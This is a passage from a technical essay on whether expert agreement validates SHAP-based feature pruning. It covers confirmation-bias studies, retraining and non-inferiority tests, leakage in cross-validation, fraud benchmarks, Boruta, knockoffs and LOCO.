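The agronomists' agreement with each other shows how much agreement a team could reasonably expect from SHAP. Any two of the three agronomists share three of their five choices on average. If SHAP also shared three with each of them, it would agree with the agronomists as well as they agree with each other. If the agronomists shared only one or two choices, which is about what chance would produce, a close match between SHAP and one of them would depend mostly on which agronomist the team had asked.

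Published measurements of this kind are hard to find. Hossain and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, of 0.71 for their ten clinicians and call this substantial agreement. The clinicians rated usefulness, so the figure shows that they had similar views on which formats were helpful, not on which variables predict heart disease. The means and standard deviations in the paper's table imply a lower alpha for the three listed formats, about 0.45, if the ratings are treated as ordinary numbers. The reported figure may include other ratings, such as those for the single-patient SHAP plots.

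The software study reports agreement on labels, but not on the experts' ratings of SHAP and LIME. Two of its authors checked whether reports described architecture technical debt, and their agreement was good, with kappa values of 0.70 for one sample and 0.81 for another. In an earlier step, however, all three authors independently relabelled 116 reports that previous researchers had classified as this kind of debt, and all three accepted only 57. If specialists disagree this often about what counts as a case, they may also disagree about which words should identify one.

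### Language models as stand-in experts

Experts are expensive and busy, so some researchers use large language models instead. They can prompt a language model to explain a case and compare its explanation with SHAP's, or prompt it to evaluate an explanation from SHAP or LIME.

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach. They trained XGBoost to predict deaths in intensive care, then gave a language model each patient's data and the predicted risk. One version used a single prompt. The other split the work into four steps: interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, weighing possible causes and writing the explanation.

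For 14 patients, the researchers compared the factors in each account with the three variables that had the largest SHAP values. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.171 for the single prompt and 0.077 for the four-step version. Two lists of three that share one variable have a similarity of 0.20, so the accounts typically shared at most one variable with the SHAP list. If the model had 20 variables, two random lists of three would have an average similarity of 0.09.

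The four-step version scored much higher for using clinical guidelines (0.762 against 0.143) and slightly higher for plausibility. An explanation can therefore follow medical guidance more closely while departing further from the model's SHAP attributions. A human expert who explains a patient's risk from textbook knowledge could do the same. The evidence is thin because the study has few cases and used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a language model far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

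*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, to rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other methods on eight qualities, each from 1 to 7. The model gave its ratings in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Clarity received the highest average, 5.70, and faithfulness averaged 4.23.

The researchers also asked 48 people, recruited online, to rate explanations for one customer of a telephone company. Across 32 average scores, the human and machine ratings had a correlation of 0.69. Some of that correlation may arise because both groups rated some qualities higher than others. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for how well the explanation supported action, but each correlation is based on only four explanations. The participants were not specialists, so the study doesn't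 show whether GPT-5.4 can replace an agronomist or a doctor.

Its faithfulness ratings poorly predicted the results of the standard removal test, which deletes variables in order of importance and measures how far the prediction moves. For SHAP and LIME explanations, the correlation between ratings and test results was −0.13. The ratings did correlate with the stability of the explanations, at 0.66 to 0.75, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect SHAP's generally higher scores on both.

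The prompt given to GPT-5.4 included the name of the method that had produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the model's faithfulness ratings. The ratings may therefore reflect the methods' reputations, much as some of the practitioners interviewed by Krishna and colleagues chose between explanations based on the theory behind each tool. Running the same model again would not provide an independent rating, because repeated runs share the same training and biases.

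## When expert agreement only confirms prior beliefs

However a team measures agreement, the result is weak evidence unless experts would have been less likely to agree after a bad pruning. Suppose a team is initially 60% sure that its pruning was sound. Experts approve the SHAP ranking after 90% of sound prunings, but also after 70% of harmful ones. If they approve this one, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the pruning was sound:

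0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.54 / 0.82 = 0.66

The approval raises the team's confidence by only six percentage points. If experts approved just 20% of harmful prunings, the same approval would raise the team's confidence to 87%.

| Approval after a sound pruning | Approval after a harmful pruning | Probability of soundness if experts approve | Probability of soundness if experts object |
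|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When experts approve 70% of harmful prunings and 90% of sound ones, an objection changes the probability that a pruning is sound much more than an approval does. Experts object to harmful prunings three times as often as to sound ones (30% against 10%), but they approve sound ones only 1.3 times as often as harmful ones. A team that explains away an objection therefore discards the more informative result.

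Asking more experts helps less than it seems. If five experts judged independently and all approved, the probability that the pruning is harmless would be 0.84, below the 0.87 from one expert who approves only 20% of harmful prunings. Experts in the same field share textbooks and training, so their approvals are not independent.

### A heart-valve model built from approved variables

In *Decision Trees for Predicting Mortality in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation*, Mamprin, Zelis and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which patients would die within a year of receiving a new heart valve through a catheter, using the records of 270 patients from a Dutch hospital, 30 of whom had died. They trained a model on all the records, ranked the variables by mean absolute SHAP, and discussed the highest-ranked ones with cardiologists. They then trained the final model on 13 variables that the cardiologists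 had confirmed and that best separated the patients who died from those who survived.

Any later comparison of the final model's variables with the cardiologists' knowledge was bound to show a match. In the calculation above, both approval rates would be 100%, and the probability of soundness would stay at 0.60. Experts can reasonably help choose variables, but a team can't count the same approval again as validation.

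Mamprin and colleagues also tested the model's predictions by leaving out one patient at a time, training on the rest and predicting the outcome for the patient left out. They reported an AUC of 0.83, which is probably too high because every patient had already contributed to the SHAP ranking used to choose the variables.

Some of their clinical explanations would have fitted almost any result. For example, they wrote that a low peak pressure gradient across the old valve can indicate a weak left ventricle, and that a high one indicates severe narrowing, which can be fatal if left untreated. They could therefore have explained a link between death and either a low or a high gradient. The average gradient was 65 in the patients who died and 75 in the survivors, a difference small enough to be chance. All the patients had received treatment, so the danger of untreated narrowing explained little.

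Smoking was also among the 13 variables, and the researchers took this as further proof that it lowers the chance of survival after an operation. Their own table gives a different picture:

| Smoking status | Survivors | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 180 of 240 (75%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Non-smokers, among those recorded | 67% | 67% |
| Former smokers, among those recorded | 25% | 25% |
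| Current smokers, among those recorded | 8% | 8% |

Smoking habits were the same in patients who died and patients who survived, but the hospital had more often failed to record them for those who died. The model treated a blank entry as a separate category, so it could use the blanks to predict death. Mamprin and colleagues acknowledge that missing values carry information and can move a variable up or down the ranking.

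Smoking's importance probably came mostly from these blanks, although the model could also have combined smoking with other variables. Twelve patients are too few to show that smoking is harmless. A cardiologist who saw "smoking" on the list would approve of it without learning that the model might be relying on missing entries.

A proxy can look as sensible as a cause. Beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, appeared in the records of 37% of the patients who died and 11% of the survivors. The researchers explained that doctors prescribe these drugs for heart failure and irregular heart rhythms, both of which affect survival. If so, the prescription is a proxy for these conditions, but it fits clinical knowledge as well as the conditions themselves would.

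Mamprin and colleagues also discarded several variables that they called relevant, including sex, previous heart attacks and a standard grade of heart-failure symptoms. They did this to get the best results on their own data, and warned that the model might work less well elsewhere. A cardiologist could also have explained why any of the discarded variables might matter, so clinical plausibility didn't determine which ones stayed.

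### Choices that experts don't see

Experts are also likely to approve a harmful pruning if their field had already endorsed every variable that could be ranked. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022) used 110 measures of student behaviour, such as how regularly students watched videos, to predict who would pass a university course. All 110 came from nine earlier papers on student success, so an educator who knew those papers could have defended almost any five as the most important.

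Analysts' expectations can have a similar effect. An analyst may look for a bug or change a setting if the first SHAP plot looks odd, but check no further if it looks right. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) notes that data scientists who have spent a long time on a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believed.

Suppose a ranking looks sensible 60% of the time after a sound pruning and 30% of the time after a harmful one. If the first model tried gives a sensible ranking, the probability that the pruning was sound rises from 0.60 to 0.75. But if the analyst tries up to four models and keeps the first sensible ranking, the chance of finding one is 97% after a sound pruning and 76% after a harmful one, assuming the rankings are independent. A sensible ranking then raises the probability only to 0.66. Experts who see only the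 final plot can't tell whether 0.75 or 0.66 applies.

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) examined how much freedom this kind of search allows. For each of 23 datasets, they took the most important variable in a baseline model and checked whether it stayed in the top three in more accurate models. In about a third of the datasets, it stayed there in every more accurate model they found. In a similar share, it dropped out of the top three in almost all of them. Redundant variables make such drops possible. The researchers present no evidence that anyone deliberately searches for a convenient explanation.

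### Experiments on agreement and trust

*Trusting the Explainers* also tested whether experts could recognise a false explanation. Twenty-one university educators first chose the variables they expected to indicate passing or failing. They then saw three unnamed explanations for each of two courses, one from SHAP, one from LIME, and one that the researchers had falsified by switching some variables from signs of passing to signs of failing.

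Judging by the published percentages, the educators preferred SHAP in 17 of 42 choices, LIME in 13 and the false explanation in 12. For one course, five of the 11 educators chose the false explanation. SHAP and LIME averaged 15 choices each, 1.25 times as many as the false explanation. This is close to the ratio of 1.3 between the 90% and 70% approval rates in the opening example. The study tested explanations rather than prunings, and the numbers are small, but it suggests that a 70% approval rate for bad results is realistic.

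The researchers suggest that the educators chose whichever explanation best matched their prior beliefs, but the evidence for this is modest. The variables the educators had picked matched the passing or failing labels in their preferred explanation only 26% of the time. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) adds that 47% of the picked variables were in the preferred explanation's top three. Random picks from the eight or 11 variables shown would have been in the top three roughly 27 to 38% of the time.

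A study of pathologists measured confirmation bias more directly. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated them again with an AI system's answer in view. The researchers then looked at cases in which both of the expert's estimates were wrong, and worked out how much weight the AI's answer and the expert's first estimate had in the final one:

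| AI's answer | Weight of AI's answer | Weight of first estimate | Expert's average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the expert's, and wrong in the same direction | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| Further from the expert's | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

The experts relied more on the AI, and were more confident, when it repeated their mistake. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect. A case counted as close only if the expert's final estimate was wrong in the same direction as their first estimate and the AI's. This excluded cases where experts rejected the bad advice and corrected themselves. The further cases had no such restriction. The close cases may also have involved easier images, which could explain some of the extra confidence.

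Other professionals show a similar pattern. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that mental-health professionals and psychology students were more likely to trust and accept a mock AI system's advice when it matched their own diagnosis. *'Just like I thought'* reports the same for Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system, and found that explanations had no effect on their trust. Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Two thirds of the errors occurred when the AI confirmed a wrong judgement the doctor had already made.

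True but irrelevant information can also increase agreement. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted every Black man would fail a law exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass (94.8%). The researchers showed 83 online participants eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group also saw accuracy figures, charts of each candidate's grades and background, and profiles of similar candidates. This group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. No participant fully identified the two variables the model used.

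The participants were not specialists, and the researchers deliberately withheld importance scores, which would have exposed the model's reliance on race and sex. The result is not a test of SHAP, but it suggests that experts may be more likely to approve a ranking that comes with a high accuracy figure and several detailed charts.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found the opposite pattern among ten clinicians, with those who had practiced longer following the AI more often.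 In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled 32% of people with experience of AI and 40% of those without it, but the experienced group was also slightly less willing to switch when the AI was right.

Explanations don't always change decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that participants valued explanations and looked at them more, but did not accept significantly more recommendations or become more confident. The experiments don't establish a single rate at which people approve bad results, and most concern a system's advice rather than a list of variables. Still, they give a team no reason to assume the rate is as low as 20%.

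### Scoring explanations against guidelines

Some researchers replace the expert with a written guideline, which at least doesn't change after they see the results. Shah, ten Teije and Volders, in *Can We Trust Explanation!*, trained a model to predict breast-cancer treatments from synthetic records of 60,000 patients. They compared SHAP and LIME explanations with Dutch treatment guidelines, using variables such as tumour grade, age and HER2 status (whether the tumour has high levels of a certain protein). The guidelines gave each variable high, medium or low importance, and the score was:

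Γ = matching variables / all guideline variables

A variable matches if the guidelines give it high importance and its attribution is above zero, or if they give it low importance and its attribution is exactly zero. SHAP generally scored higher than LIME.

As printed, the formula can never count a medium-importance variable as a match, or a high-importance variable with a negative attribution, even when the negative sign is medically correct. For example, a HER2-negative tumour should lower the predicted chance of drugs that target HER2, but the formula would count that negative attribution as a mismatch. A tiny positive attribution also counts as much as a large one. This may favour SHAP, which usually gives most variables some score, over LIME, which often lists only a few.

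Even a better formula would leave a more basic problem, because the score would still measure agreement with the guidelines rather than faithfulness to the model. As with the experts' ratings in the tissue paper, a faithful explanation would score badly if the model ignored the recommended variables, and a tool could get a perfect score by copying the guidelines without using the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to plausibility scores in general.

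*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reports a related argument that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness. The guideline score is therefore more useful for judging a model than for comparing SHAP with LIME. If doctors follow the guidelines, a model that predicts their treatment decisions should rely on the guideline variables. But a team could use the score to judge the model only if it had already established that the explanation was faithful. Shah and colleagues separately measured how closely each tool reproduced the model's predictions, and SHAP did better overall, although they tested only ten patients.

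### What expert knowledge can catch

Expert knowledge is evidence, and some of it is about the data rather than the model. Before training, Shah and colleagues consulted a physician and removed the patient and tumour identification numbers. Such numbers can leak the outcome if, for example, a hospital assigns separate blocks of them to different departments. As with the harvest trucks, someone who knows how the records are kept could spot the problem from a list of columns.

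Explanations can help people find errors when they are looking for them. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), online participants tried to tell whether a dataset had a problem with missing values. The 20 who saw SHAP explanations averaged 67% accuracy, better than those who saw LIME explanations or only the model's predictions. They were looking for a fault, whereas an expert reviewing a pruned model usually only has to say whether the ranking looks reasonable.

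*Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (2022) describes a similar use in producing official statistics. When data users report an error that the algorithm missed, business experts and data scientists look at the variables behind its decision, similar cases in the training data, and the model's decision rules, so they begin with evidence that something is wrong. Attitude may matter too. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a study of 23 data scientists, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that curiosity drove novices' use of such tools, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution.

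Knowledge from outside the dataset matters most when the dataset is small. In the heart-valve study, average creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was 122 in the patients who died and 106 in the survivors. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The data alone are therefore weak evidence that creatinine matters, but cardiologists already know from other patients that kidney failure raises the risk of death, which is a good reason to keep the variable.

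Bayes' rule shows why this advantage shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a small dataset multiplies the odds that a variable matters by 1.5. Someone who started at 50% would end at 60%, while an expert who started at 80% would end at 86%. If a large dataset multiplied the odds by 1,000, both would end at 99.9% or higher. In either case, the expert's knowledge comes from evidence that predates the SHAP plot. If a team has already used that knowledge to choose the variables, it gains no new evidence when the expert recognises them in the plot.

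### Asthma and the value of surprise

A dangerous pattern in a well-known pneumonia project was noticed because it was surprising. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

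The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this care reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. But if a hospital had used the prediction to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the care that made them low-risk. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the simpler models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned this pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

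The doctors could object because the rule showed whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP would only have listed asthma as important, and a lung specialist would probably have agreed. The asthma column still predicted deaths well under the hospitals' existing treatment policy, so the doctors' surprise didn't mean that it was useless or should be deleted. Deleting it might not have removed the problem either, since other columns, such as asthma medication, could have contained the same information.

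The childhood-pneumonia study also attributed immunodeficiency's low rank to early treatment, without testing that explanation. A treatment effect may be the right explanation or just a convenient one, and a team can only find out by checking who received the treatment and when.

### Unexpected variables that may be real

Experts can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a variable that predicts the outcome. Bashkirova and Krpan found that people who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when an AI disagreed with them. This scepticism helps when the AI is wrong, but it can lead an expert to dismiss a new finding.

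Deleting the variables that experts reject can remove more real predictors than spurious ones, even if experts seldom reject real predictors. Suppose a SHAP top 20 contains 16 real predictors and 4 spurious ones, and experts reject 10% of the real ones and 30% of the spurious ones. On average, they would reject 1.6 real predictors and 1.2 spurious ones. Deleting these would lower the spurious share of the list only from 20% to 16%. An expert's objection is therefore a better reason to investigate a variable than to delete it.

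Mamprin and colleagues' model gave importance to the month in which a patient recovered from the procedure, which was surprising because the month is not an obvious measure of heart disease. To investigate, they compared this pattern with survival at another hospital and found a similar trend over certain months. They suggested that seasonal illnesses and temperature-related complications might explain it.

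Checking the other hospital's data was a better test than asking whether the variable made sense, because the data could have contradicted the finding. The test was still fairly weak, because the original data had only 30 deaths over 12 months, an average of 2.5 per month, and a match over "certain months" leaves some freedom to choose which months count. The researchers report no such outside check for smoking, which fitted what cardiologists already believed.

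## Tests that can validate a pruning step

A team can test each of the four claims that "validated" may cover, and each test has a result that would count against the claim:

| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful to the model | Delete the top-ranked variables and see how far the prediction moves | Deleting random variables moves it as far |
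| The kept data suffice for prediction | Train with and without the removed data and compare errors on unpruned cases | The loss could exceed a margin set in advance |
| The removed data were not needed | Repeat the comparison for rare cases and for groups of deleted columns | Some cases get much worse predictions, or a deleted group improves them |
| The kept variables drive the outcome | Change a variable in a trial, or use another causal design | The outcome doesn't respond |

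The freight study showed how to test faithfulness. Testing the claims about prediction, needless data and causes takes more work.

### Retraining on full and pruned data

The comparison needs two models of the same type, one trained on all the data and one on the pruned data. Before pruning anything, the team sets aside test cases and leaves them alone. Both models then predict those cases, and the loss from pruning is:

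Δ = error of the pruned model − error of the full model

The team also has to decide beforehand on a margin δ, the largest loss it would accept in return for what pruning saves. The pruning passes if the upper end of a confidence interval for Δ is below δ. Medical researchers use the same rule, a non-inferiority test, to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one.

Suppose δ is 0.02 and the pruned model's error is 0.005 higher. If the standard error of that difference is 0.006, the upper 95% limit is about 0.015 and the pruning passes. If the standard error is 0.02, the limit is about 0.038 and the pruning fails, although the difference is far from statistically significant. Both prunings would have passed under the rule used in the pneumonia-severity study, which was to find the smallest set of variables without a significant drop in AUC.

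A sensible margin for lost accuracy depends on the benefit of pruning. In the soybean study, the heaviest pruning cut training time from 833 seconds to 706. Saving about two minutes of computing would not justify much loss of accuracy, but a hospital might accept a larger loss if pruning let it stop running an expensive blood test.

Franics and Darr say in their method section that they measured accuracy on the refined dataset. If they pruned the test cases too, they may have removed the hardest ones, as happened in the drought example, where error appeared to fall when it had actually risen.

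A model's errors also change when a team retrains it on the same data. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes an acceptance test for model updates, cites replication studies in which the variation between random seeds and data splits was as large as the reported difference. The team should therefore train each version with several seeds.

Confidence intervals from cross-validation can also be too narrow. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran controlled experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 55% of the time. The usual formula treats the test folds as independent, but the models tested on them share most of their training data. A more conservative formula raised coverage to about 87%.

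### Why selection belongs inside each fold

In five-fold cross-validation, a team splits the rows into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The method works only if the test part had no influence on the model. If the team first ranks the columns using all the rows, the outcomes in every test part have already influenced which columns were chosen.

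Choosing columns with the test rows included can make a model seem to predict pure noise. Suppose a table has 100 rows and 1,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the outcome. By chance, the ten strongest correlations with the outcome will typically be about 0.25 or more in size. If the team picks those ten columns using all 100 rows and then holds out 20 for testing, the correlations will, on average, hold in the test rows too, and the model will seem to work. If the team picks its ten columns from the 80 training rows alone, their correlations in the test rows will average zero, and the test will correctly show that the model cannot predict the outcome.

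Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much selecting columns on all the rows, instead of only the training rows, inflates AUC. Sharma added 150 to 300 noise columns to each of eight datasets and kept the 25 columns most closely related to the outcome. Selecting on all the rows raised the apparent AUC by 0.019 on average. The rise was 0.007 for random forests, which can ignore many useless columns, and about 0.025 for logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour method.

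Those noise columns made the problem worse than it is in many real tables. Roth found almost no inflation from feature selection at typical sizes (the median dataset had 18 columns and about 1,900 rows). In 49 datasets with more than one column for every ten rows, the average inflation was 0.018, close to Sharma's figure. Choosing among several models by their test scores caused more inflation, at 0.040. A team makes that mistake if it tries several SHAP cutoffs and reports the one with the best test result.

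The team can choose a cutoff without using the test rows by running a second cross-validation inside each training part. They use the inner folds to choose the cutoff and the outer fold to test the result. Each outer round may keep different columns, so, as *BRIDGE* points out, this nested design estimates how well the pruning procedure works rather than how good one particular list of columns is.

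The cross-validation folds also have to match the claim being tested. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of 600 brain-wave recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent cases if the model is meant for new people. Soybean fields in the same season share much of their weather, so a team that wants to predict next year's yields should hold out whole seasons. Thousands of records from 12 seasons then provide only 12 independent tests.

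### Two fraud studies

A 2024 benchmark on card fraud compared SHAP with the importance scores that tree models produce during training. It used 284,807 transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and five tree-based classifiers. For each classifier, the researchers kept the top 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 of 29 columns under each ranking and scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. Built-in importance did better in five of the 25 comparisons, four of them with CatBoost. SHAP did better in one, and the rest were ties. The researchers pooled the results and concluded that built-in importance was significantly better.

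The researchers ranked the columns on the whole dataset before cross-validation, so the data in every test fold influenced which columns were chosen. Both rankings had this advantage, which was probably small with only 29 columns but may not have been equal. The significance tests also treated 50 scores from repeated splits of the same data as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Because the researchers compared the short lists only with each other, and not with a model trained on all 29 columns, the benchmark can show which ranking was better but not whether either pruning was safe.

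Twenty-eight of the dataset's columns were anonymous components with names like V14, which had the unintended benefit that nobody could approve a feature ranking just because it looked familiar.

Solovko (2026), in *ML-driven detection and reduction of ballast information in multi-modal datasets*, compared pruned models with a full one. "Ballast" is Solovko's word for data that take up space without adding useful information. On another set of fraud data, a SHAP cutoff reduced 432 columns to 69. AUC rose from 0.9131 to 0.9147, F1 fell from 0.3422 to 0.3365, and training time fell from 94 seconds to 36.

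The published rates are consistent with a test set of 40,000 transactions, 1,420 of them fraudulent. In that case, the full model caught 1,098 frauds and raised 3,900 false alarms, while the pruned model caught 1,096 and raised 3,998. A bank might well accept 98 more false alarms in exchange for a model with a sixth of the columns.

The evidence is still weak because it comes from one 80/20 split without confidence intervals. With 1,420 frauds, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.005, three times the apparent gain. The error in the difference would be smaller because both models scored the same transactions, but Solovko doesn't estimate it. Solovko also chose cutoffs partly based on model performance and doesn't mention using separate data for that choice.

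In the same comparison, compressing the 432 columns into 23 combinations raised AUC to 0.998 and F1 to 0.91. The combinations can't contain information that the columns lacked, so a leak or a different test set is a more likely explanation than a real gain.

Solovko also offers agreement between selection methods as validation. SHAP selected 67 columns and Lasso selected 66, with 50 in common, compared with about 10 expected by chance. So the two methods found many of the same predictive columns in the same data. But the overlap doesn't show whether a column that both methods dropped could help to detect a rare type of fraud. Retraining the model tests this if the team reports errors for the rare types separately.

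### Whether SHAP selection wins elsewhere

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent benchmark, compared 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets with five types of model. It did not include SHAP. Selecting features by importance scores from random forests and single decision trees led to the best predictions. The choice of selection method mattered more than the choice of model, so a strong model did not make up for a poor selection.

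Zhao, Liu and Parilina (2025), in *Strategic inputs*, tested a method related to SHAP that applies Shapley's formula to prediction error. They kept the top 80% of columns on ten datasets and compared the result with permutation importance, which shuffles a column and measures how much worse the model gets. On the five classification datasets, the Shapley method was clearly better on two and worse on one. Predicting soybean yield is a regression problem, and on the regression datasets the Shapley method did badly, often losing more than 10% in R² (the share of variance explained), while permutation importance stayed close to the full model.

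Smaller studies have mixed results. In *Machine Learning-Based Framework for Pre-Impact Same-Level Fall and Fall-from-Height Detection*, a model using all 168 variables had an F1 of 0.895, compared with 0.885 for the 50 variables chosen by SHAP and 0.888 for the 149 chosen by permutation importance. Combining the two methods kept 153 variables and gave an F1 of 0.901. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) reports that its own Shapley-based selector outperformed the competing methods on nine datasets, but researchers often find that their own method performs best.

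Together with Shi and Zhao's near-tie, these results suggest that SHAP selection usually performs about as well as simpler rankings, with some clear losses and a few wins. A team can't use these results to predict the outcome on its own dataset and would learn more from one retraining run.

### Planted noise and shuffled copies

Retraining shows whether the deleted columns mattered as a group. A team can also test whether a selection method recognises useless columns by adding some and counting how many the method keeps. Schäfer and colleagues added random columns equal to 50%, 75% or 100% of the original number and measured the share of selected columns that were original. At the 50% level, picking columns at random would score 67%.

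Planted noise also helps estimate how many useless columns remain. If a method keeps 3 of 100 planted columns, it would keep about 6 of 200 useless columns already in the table, provided they behave like the planted ones. Real useless columns are often harder to reject than uncorrelated planted noise because they are correlated with useful columns.

A bad selection can get a high noise score. A method that kept five copies of the strongest column and dropped everything else of value would score 100%. In *SelectArena*, the F-test, which scores each column separately, was among the best at rejecting noise, but such a test would miss the casing temperature in the earlier suppressor example. A method that removes redundant columns did worse than random selection. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that it was discarding real but redundant columns. Each method had to return a fixed number of columns,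 so noise columns could replace the discarded ones.

A fairer test would also include useful columns. The soybean study's synthetic data already had 20, so Franics and Darr could have reported how many were kept alongside their count of noise variables.

*RobustModelMaker* (2026) describes how Boruta, a selection method built around random forests, compares real columns with shuffled copies. Boruta copies every column and shuffles each copy, which keeps its values but breaks its link to the outcome. It then trains a forest on the real and shuffled columns together and checks which real columns score higher than the best shuffled copy. It repeats this with new shuffles until it has accepted or rejected each column.

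The usual rule compares a column's record with coin tosses. If each round were a fair toss, a column would beat the best copy in at least 16 of 20 rounds only 0.6% of the time. But the rounds reuse the same rows, so a chance correlation in those rows can favor a useless column in every round. Boruta is designed to keep every relevant column, including proxies and near-copies, so it won't produce the shortest sufficient list.

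Boruta can test expert opinion about which variables matter. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) used a variant of Boruta to check whether each criterion that official regulations set for a research grant predicted researchers' classification better than shuffled data. Being in the regulations did not help a criterion pass.

### Knockoffs

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) point out in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that keeping the highest-ranked variables does not control how many useless ones are selected. They argue that a variable should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. Shapley values did not meet this condition in the taxicab game.

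Knockoffs select variables by that standard and limit the errors. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a column, made without looking at the outcome. Unlike Boruta's shuffled copies, it keeps the original's correlations with the other columns. If a column is useless, swapping it with its knockoff makes no statistical difference, so each is equally likely to look more important. The team trains a model on both and calculates for each column j:

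Wⱼ = importance of column j − importance of its knockoff

It then finds the smallest threshold t for which:

{1 + number of columns with Wⱼ ≤ −t} / {number of columns with Wⱼ ≥ t} ≤ q

It keeps the columns with Wⱼ of at least t. Useless columns fall on either side of zero equally often, so the count below −t estimates how many useless columns lie above t. The procedure guarantees a limit on the false discovery rate:

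E{useless columns kept / max(columns kept, 1)} ≤ q

Suppose the target false discovery rate, q, is 0.2. If 12 columns score higher than their knockoffs by at least t and one scores lower by at least t, the ratio is (1 + 1)/12, or about 0.17. This is below q, so the team keeps the 12 columns and expects that, on average, at most a fifth of the columns selected this way will be useless.

The 1 in the numerator makes knockoffs a poor fit for tables with few columns. With q at 0.1, the ratio can't fall to q unless at least ten columns are selected, so a soybean table with ten variables would keep all of them or none. The guarantee also requires a good model of how the columns relate to each other, and observational SHAP has the same difficulty.

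Knockoffs limit how many useless columns a team keeps. Their main limitation for pruning is that they don't control how many useful columns the team deletes, which is the error that matters when deleting columns. A weak but real predictor may fail to beat its knockoff simply because the dataset is small.

### Leaving columns out

Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, measures the loss from a deletion directly. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it for squared error as:

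LOCO(j) = error of the best model without column j − error of the best model with all columns

"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" recommends a modified version of LOCO (leave out covariates) over Shapley values, partly because LOCO's meaning is clear. But correlation between columns distorts LOCO too. In a linear model where a column has one correlated partner, its LOCO is its squared coefficient times its variance times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, LOCO is 19% of what it would be if the columns were independent. At 0.99 it is 2%, and for exact copies it is zero.

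That zero is correct for deleting one column, but deleting every column with a zero would remove all five soil-moisture columns from the earlier example if they were exact copies. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest leaving out groups of columns. The team starts with one column, adds the column most correlated with it, then the next most correlated, and recalculates LOCO each time. If the value jumps when the fifth moisture column joins the group, the team knows it must keep at least one of the five.

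Their preferred version divides LOCO by the part of the column's variance that the other columns can't explain, which helps show how strongly the outcome depends on that column. The undivided version is better for pruning because it gives the actual loss. It is the Δ of the retraining test when computed for the whole deleted set at once.

The choice of model can still distort the importance estimate. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, ordinary random forests increasingly underestimated a variable's importance as its correlation with the others rose. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely fixed this. A team that gets an estimate near zero from one type of model should try another type before deleting the variable.

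### Causal claims

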